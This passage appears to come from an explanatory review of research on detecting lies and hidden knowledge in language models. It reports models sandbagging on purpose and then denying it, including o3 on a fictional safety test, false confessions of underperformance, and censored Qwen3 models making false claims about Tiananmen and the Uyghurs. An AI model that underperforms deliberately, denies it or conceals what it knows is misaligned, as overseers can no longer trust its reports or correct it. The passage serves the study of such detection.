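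A model may also have a hidden behaviour without knowing it. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a model trained to do badly at mathematics denied having a hidden goal. Probes caught only 5% of these supposed lies, with false alarms allowed on 2% of honest answers. A second method of reading the model's activations caught only 18 of 282. After the researchers put an example of the model's own bad work earlier in the conversation, the probes' score rose from 63% to 93% on a measure where 50% is chance.

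They concluded that their probes can detect such denials, at least in some settings. The result also suggests that the earlier denials weren't lies. The model had a habit but perhaps no belief about it until the example supplied one. The example therefore breaks the rule that a test of what a model knew must not give it the fact. Confessions are no more reliable than denials. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an ordinary model, Llama 3.3 70B, falsely admitted to underperforming on purpose in answer to three of 11 questions, and a smaller Llama model did so in answer to six.

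Some models conceal knowledge without having been trained to do so for a study. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor politically sensitive subjects. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, the Qwen3 models often made false claims but sometimes told the truth. The researchers took the true answers as evidence that the models knew the facts. When they asked a censored model to judge whether its own answers were true, it did almost as well as an uncensored one. Several methods made the censored model more truthful, but none eliminated the false answers.

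This is better evidence of concealment than a wrong answer alone, because the model can recognise its own falsehoods. But the researchers preferred questions that produced a mixture of true and false answers, so the results provide little evidence about facts that a model never reveals. The developers also trained the model to censor, so the censorship isn't spontaneous. It could be a reflex, like the wrong answers for Alice, in which case the model has the knowledge but no wish to mislead.

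Spontaneous cases are harder to interpret. Cywiński and colleagues cite one in which OpenAI's model o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety test and then denied it. Nobody had trained it to, but it might have been playing a part because the test was fictional. Smith and colleagues point out that the most sophisticated examples they know of depend on reasoning that the model writes down, so people can read its intention there. A detector that works on those examples might only be picking up the written reasoning, and might miss a model that deceives without writing out its reasoning.

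One proposed test of lie detectors doesn't require anyone to label a lie. Two equally good players meet in a game that rewards lying, and only one of them has the detector. If the detector is useless, each player should win half the games. If the player with the detector wins 60% of them, 1,000 games provide about 29 bits of evidence that it helps. However, these players lie because the game calls for it, so the detector might still fail on a model that has its own reason to lie.
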